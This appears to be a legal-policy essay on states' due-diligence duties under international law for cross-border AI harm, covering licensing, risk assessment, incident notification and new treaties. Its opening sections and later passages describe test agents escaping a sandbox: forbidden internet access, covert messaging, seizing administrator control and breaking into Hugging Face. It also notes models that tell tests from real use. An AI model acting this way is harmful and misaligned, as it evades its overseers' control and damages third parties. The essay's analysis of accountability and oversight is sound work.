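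The no-harm rule depends on the risk of harm, so a government does not have to predict a particular act, just as a nuclear regulator does not have to know which valve will fail. OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of the risk. Its technical report records that in late May a team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. The company took the system offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

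This evidence undermines the claim that nobody could have foreseen such a break-in. It does not show that the American government foresaw it, since a company's knowledge is not automatically the state's. France would have to argue that a diligent government would have asked the company what it knew. That argument is stronger for AI than for ordinary internet traffic, because inspecting a few companies that test dangerous capabilities takes much less work than watching a whole network. Officials also had public warnings. OpenAI's July statement cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that models could increasingly sustain long and complex cyber operations. Those findings did not cover whether models would escape from a test.

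A government that faces a similar incident after July 2026 will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen it. OpenAI called this incident unprecedented but expects such incidents to become more common. The legal standard remains unsettled, and Oyarzábal has asked the Commission for a fuller analysis of when a state "ought to have known".

### Several countries in the causal chain

An AI company may train a model in one country and publish it for anyone to download. Someone in a second country may remove its safeguards. Criminals in a third may then use the altered version against a fourth, and each of the first three governments can blame the other two.

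Sergey Sayapin, a law professor in Almaty, argues in *International Law for a Fragile World* that international law deals with identifiable actors, whereas technological harm arises from systems that no single actor controls. Trading algorithms have caused market crashes within minutes without anyone intending it. The NotPetya malware of 2017 was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. Sayapin writes that responsibility still exists formally in such cases, but control has become too diffuse for it to mean much in practice.

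The diagnosis weakens attempts to attribute an AI system's acts to a state more than it weakens due diligence. Under a duty of diligence, each state answers for its own failure at the stage it controls. The first country answers for how it supervised training and release, the second for the alteration, and the third for the criminals. Several states can therefore breach their duties over the same attack. Sayapin himself proposes due diligence as a remedy, although he writes that it "must be reformulated" as a continuous duty to anticipate risk. Sceptics can fairly take that as an admission that the present duty falls short, but the ILC prevention articles already require a state to assess risk before it authorises an activity.

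The Hugging Face case is simpler than most because the same company trained and ran the models. The main model was an internal research prototype, so the host state was the only government well placed to supervise it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in Europe, where its provider has security and reporting duties under the EU's AI Act, as European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. Other companies' systems were also involved, since the agents used accounts on four outside services, one of them as a relay, and exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's briefing, finds it unclear who is responsible for an agent's acts.

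Proving where an attack came from could be a greater obstacle than legal doctrine. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it, it did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model or one anybody could download. If OpenAI had not come forward, France might not have known which state to complain about. The Corfu Channel judgment allows circumstantial evidence, but this would not have helped, because a victim must first know which state's territory to look at.

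Compensation raises a separate problem. In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court held that a state can breach a duty to prevent even if its efforts would have failed, but it refused compensation because nobody had shown that proper efforts would have averted the killings. AI also has no equivalent of the estimates that divide emissions among countries. France would have to show that a particular safeguard, such as a requirement to halt testing after the June alert, would probably have prevented its loss.

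### Breach before harm

Coco and Dias's view that breach requires harm conflicts with the 2025 climate opinion, which treats a failure of diligence as wrongful in itself. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a state could breach the duty by leaving a dangerous activity unregulated, even if no accident had happened yet.

The Court's reasoning may not extend to AI. The Court was interpreting a duty to protect the environment. Ridings has pointed out that the climate opinions did not settle the legal character of due diligence in general or explain what a "stringent" standard requires beyond an ordinary one. Climate harm is also well under way, and scientists agree on its cause, while they agree far less about the gravest risks from AI.

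Solar geoengineering is in some ways a closer comparison, because states have not deployed it and its dangers are known mainly from models. Two months before the climate opinion, Sulyok argued that the technology is already limited by the duty to prevent harm, which covers risk as well as damage. Sulyok acknowledged that no judgment had yet found a breach of the duty's forward-looking part without material harm. In the nearest precedent, which is procedural, the International Court of Justice held in 2015 that Costa Rica had violated customary law by building a road along its border with Nicaragua without an environmental impact assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

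Sulyok sets out three ways to read the duty. It might ban a technology until cross-border harm can be ruled out, allow it with safeguards such as prior assessment and openness, or only require states to limit its side effects. Sulyok rejects the last reading because it would leave little of the preventive duty. The case for a ban depends on geoengineering being likely to change the weather in other countries however carefully a state uses it. Most AI systems cause no such harm in normal use, so the second reading, which requires safeguards, is more plausible for them. Sulyok's AI example of a ban, the EU's list of prohibited practices, is legislation, so it is weak evidence of what customary law requires.

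The difference would matter if the agents had never left OpenAI's own network. On Coco and Dias's view, France would have had no grounds for complaint. On the climate opinion's approach, France could have argued that the United States was already in breach for allowing such tests without adequate supervision, and could have demanded that supervision. France would still have needed to show that the risk of significant harm abroad was foreseeable and that the duty covers this kind of harm.

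## What a diligent state would have to do, and what treaties and reports add

If the no-harm rule covers AI, a state that hosts AI developers would have to regulate them, assess the harm they might do abroad, and notify and consult the countries at risk. Judges and the International Law Commission worked out these duties for smelters, mills and dams, and no court has yet applied them to an AI laboratory. Governments have negotiated one AI treaty with similar duties, the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the European Union.

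### The reach of the Framework Convention

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024) and is not yet in force. It takes effect a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed 21, and only the European Union had ratified. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. Even if four had done so the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

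The United States and the United Kingdom have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. Until they ratify it, they must not defeat its purpose, but they are not bound by its duties. China did not join the negotiations, so it could become a party only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree. The text may influence judges even before it takes effect. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scholarly article, argues that the convention's principles can already guide the development of human rights standards.

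Private companies build most of the leading models, and the convention is less strict about them than about governments. A party must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires the party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures".

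Norway has promised to apply the principles and obligations, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, and its declaration covers companies that market, supply or use AI systems inside the Union. The declaration does not mention systems that a European company develops and sells only abroad. A neighbouring state relying on the no-harm rule would worry about those systems most. The database showed no declaration from the United States or the United Kingdom.

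The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though such activities must still comply with international law. The more important exclusion for AI laboratories covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". This exclusion does not apply if a company tests a system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

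This matters because harm can begin during testing, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in, where the main model was an unreleased prototype. The better reading is that the exclusion did not cover that test, though a party could claim otherwise. Testing attack skills with safeguards turned off has the potential to interfere with people's rights, and the text does not require actual harm. But the interference must concern human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so copying private messages would qualify more easily than copying a company's code. Article 3 also leaves unclear whether a model is "available for use" while only the developer's own staff are using it, as they may for months before release.

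The no-harm rule has no such cut-off, because the duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm abroad. If the rule covers AI at all, it covers development more fully than the treaty does.

### Regulating developers

Under *Pulp Mills* and the ILC prevention articles, a host state would have to authorise and supervise its developers and enforce its rules against them. It would first have to decide what needs authorising. A licence for public release would have given the United States no say over the tests of July 2026. A licence based on risk would be required earlier, before a company trains its most capable models or runs agents with their safeguards off, and a major upgrade would need a new licence.

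For supervision, a state would need inspectors who can read test logs and monitoring alerts, and for enforcement it would need the power to stop a test. After the June alert at OpenAI, it was up to the company's own staff whether to stop the test.

Coco and Dias reach a similar position, mainly through human rights law. They argue that states must have clear and comprehensive laws before they authorise the development, sale or use of AI that may foreseeably affect human rights within their jurisdiction. An independent body, ideally the one that grants the licence, should audit the algorithms, and the state should investigate when harm occurs. They write that states "may be required to adopt" these measures. The caution is justified because due diligence requires a reasonable effort, and a government might show that strict liability and compulsory audits protect foreigners as effectively as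 licences would.

The Framework Convention requires measures to ensure transparency, oversight and accountability, but it has no licensing clause. Article 26 requires each party to set up independent oversight with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, parties may rely on existing laws and even on guidance and other non-binding measures. That may be enough for a country with no large AI company, but a state that hosts one would find it harder to defend, because Article 1 requires parties to adjust their measures to the severity and probability of the harm.

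The main UN report on the subject, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), concentrates on institutions. This final report of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an exchange for technical standards, but did not call for national licensing. It also found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, so most of the states that could suffer cross-border harm have had little part in writing the rules.

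Practice in the host states is uneven. The EU has legislated. In the United States, California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but not to obtain a licence. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. For now it relies on cooperation. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the government's AI Security Institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

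Britain could argue that seeking an agreement is part of a reasonable effort, since a developer can move to a country with laxer rules. But the no-harm rule binds each state separately, so waiting for other states does not excuse a state from its duty. Burnham also said that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards building itself without human control. A claimant would cite this to show that voluntary measures were no longer enough.

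### Assessing risk

*Pulp Mills* requires an impact assessment but does not specify what it must cover. Coco and Dias suggest that an assessment for AI should start when developers conceive a system and continue after deployment. In their view, the state should know before deployment where the training data came from, how accurately the system performs, how it behaves in unforeseen circumstances, and whether anyone can explain its decisions. Impartial experts from varied backgrounds should carry out the review and consider foreseeable misuse by third parties as well as errors.

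The findings should lead to changes in the system, such as a threshold at which it shuts down or a way for an operator to take over. Coco and Dias do not think a human supervisor is enough. People tend to defer to machines, and untrained supervisors may not notice a mistake.

In 2021, Coco and Dias advised states to avoid machine learning systems that nobody can explain, and perhaps to go back to symbolic programs, which programmers can verify more easily. That advice has dated badly. Taken literally, it would rule out today's leading models, and it is hard to believe that customary law requires so much. Their insistence on testing systems in unplanned conditions holds up better, because AI agents regularly encounter such conditions.

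Article 16 of the Framework Convention would turn much of this into a treaty duty. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and how probable the harm is, apply repeatedly throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before a system's first use and after significant modification. The words "where appropriate" leave each party considerable discretion over testing. The article also does not specify whether the assessment must include people abroad, even though the whole purpose of an assessment under the no-harm rule is to identify risks to them.

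The article's last clause requires a party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party decides for itself which uses are incompatible, and it has to consider a ban but not impose one. The clause refers to "uses" of AI, so it would be a difficult basis for pausing the training of new models.

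All these duties assume that somebody can measure the danger. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already described models that can tell a test from real use, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities. A government that knows this cannot treat a passed test as proof of safety. It would have to require precautions that work even when the test is wrong, such as strict isolation and limits on what an agent can reach.

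Such findings help show what a state should have known, but they do not create a duty. The International AI Safety Report reviews the science and makes no policy recommendations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, has a similar mandate. Its annual reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and may not cover military uses. *Governing AI for Humanity* argues that AI needs global governance because it crosses borders, but this is advice about what states should build.

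In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated the reports of the UN's climate panel as the best available science on the risk, but it derived the duty to prevent harm from treaties and custom. AI reports would carry less weight with a court, because governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio's experts alone are responsible for their report. A government could distance itself from the experts' conclusions, but it would have more trouble disowning a warning from its own institute.

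### Notifying and consulting other states

The prior notice and six-month wait in the ILC prevention articles suit a dam, because the countries downstream are easy to identify. A general-purpose AI model may affect every country, and its developer may replace it within six months. Consulting nearly two hundred governments about each release would be impractical, and no state has tried it.

Warnings about incidents are more realistic. The articles require a state to warn without delay those likely to be affected by an emergency, and Albania was liable in *Corfu Channel* because it failed to warn. If agents from a known laboratory are breaking into computers in France, the host state can warn France first. If it does not know who the victims are, it needs a way to warn everyone. For nuclear accidents, the 1986 convention on early notification lets states send warnings through the International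 Atomic Energy Agency. AI has no equivalent agency, so for now a diligent host state could publish a notice or use the existing contacts between national cybersecurity centres.

A state that relies on the secrecy exception in the ILC prevention articles must still share what it can. To protect itself, a victim needs to know that an attack is under way, which accounts the AI agents are using and which weakness they have exploited. A government can share this without revealing how the model works. A state has a stronger reason for secrecy before any incident, when a foreign government asks for test results from which criminals or rival armies could also learn what a model can do. Even then, the host state could describe the type and scale of the danger.

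The Framework Convention has a weaker version of this duty. Article 25 states that parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It sets no deadline, does not define an incident and does not require parties to consult anyone before approving a system. Parties are only "encouraged" to include countries outside the treaty. The article goes further than the rest of the convention by expressly covering risks that arise in research and in the private sector, and the exclusion for unreleased systems does not affect it. A party that learned of an escape during testing would thus have a treaty basis for telling the other parties, though it could cite "as appropriate" as a reason to wait.

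Britain hopes to agree a broader arrangement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, when it holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails". One would have developers disclose the dangers they know of and report incidents promptly, to the public as well as to governments. Another would let independent experts check how developers manage those risks. The other two concern human control over AI and confidence that it serves good purposes.

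Under the plan everyone would be told, so no one would have to work out which countries to notify. The first duty to report would fall on the companies, which usually learn of an incident before any government does. *Governing AI for Humanity* had proposed a weaker arrangement, in which states would voluntarily share incidents that overwhelmed their own agencies. But the compact is still an aim. The government has not said that it would be legally binding or what would count as an incident, and most countries are not in the G20. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

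Existing reporting rules serve domestic authorities. Under California's law, reports go to a state agency, and a cybersecurity bill in the British Parliament would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Officials who received a report would still have to decide whether to warn anyone abroad. Hugging Face got the information in July 2026 because OpenAI came forward. A government with no procedure for passing on such warnings would struggle to show that it had made a reasonable effort.

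### Proposals for new agreements

Supporters of new agreements point out that existing law leaves the most practical questions open, including which models need a licence, how long a state has to report an incident, and who pays when several countries share the blame. Courts could settle these questions one case at a time, but few states could bring a case against the main host states.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose a two-stage treaty in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Governments would first agree on broad aims, including reducing global risks and sharing benefits, and then add detailed protocols on particular problems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that rivalry between the leading powers makes agreement difficult, but the two stages would let work begin before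 states had settled everything.

This method has had mixed results. States adopted a framework treaty on the ozone layer in 1985 and, two years later, the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals that deplete it. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits did not enter into force until 2005. AI is more like the climate case, because the restrictions would fall on an industry that the most powerful states regard as vital.

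In *We, the Robots?* (2021), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them to check that they do not divert it to weapons. The agency would spread the benefits of AI and enforce a few red lines, above all against systems that people could not control or contain. It could also receive and pass on warnings about incidents.

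Chesterman concedes that the nuclear comparison is imperfect. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI is a loose term for many technologies that spread easily. This difference matters a great deal once somebody has published a model for anyone to download, but less for training the largest models, which takes huge data centres that inspectors could find. He also observes that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. *Governing AI for Humanity* also considered such an agency but did not recommend one for now. It accepted that states might need a body with powers to verify and enforce compliance if the risks became more serious.

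Neither proposal would by itself pay the victims. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that work on AI governance has focused on preventing harm and neglected what happens afterwards. Tran looks for models in compensation for vaccine injuries, nuclear liability, financial crises and environmental damage, and suggests some combination of strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault, and a common fund that pays them.

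The right scheme depends on the harm. Where the victims are known and the loss is easy to count, private insurance may be enough. Some insurers are testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. For something on the scale of a nuclear accident, insurers pay up to a ceiling and the state often has to cover the rest. An attack on critical infrastructure would require governments to act together within hours, much as they do in a financial crisis.

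A victim claiming from a fund would not have to prove that a more careful government would have prevented the loss, the requirement that defeated the compensation claim in *Bosnian Genocide*. The no-harm rule has a precedent for this, since the indemnity in the Trail Smelter award did not depend on fault.

Tran acknowledges the difficulties and does not propose a specific institution. Nobody can yet estimate how likely the gravest harms are or how much they would cost, which makes it hard to set contributions. National laws differ on what victims may recover, and the EU failed to adopt its own proposed directive on AI liability. Taxpayers might also ask why they should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good. Competition between the leading states makes these problems harder to solve. A fund could even weaken prevention if careless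 developers paid the same as careful ones, so contributions would have to reflect how well each company manages its risks, which somebody would have to inspect.
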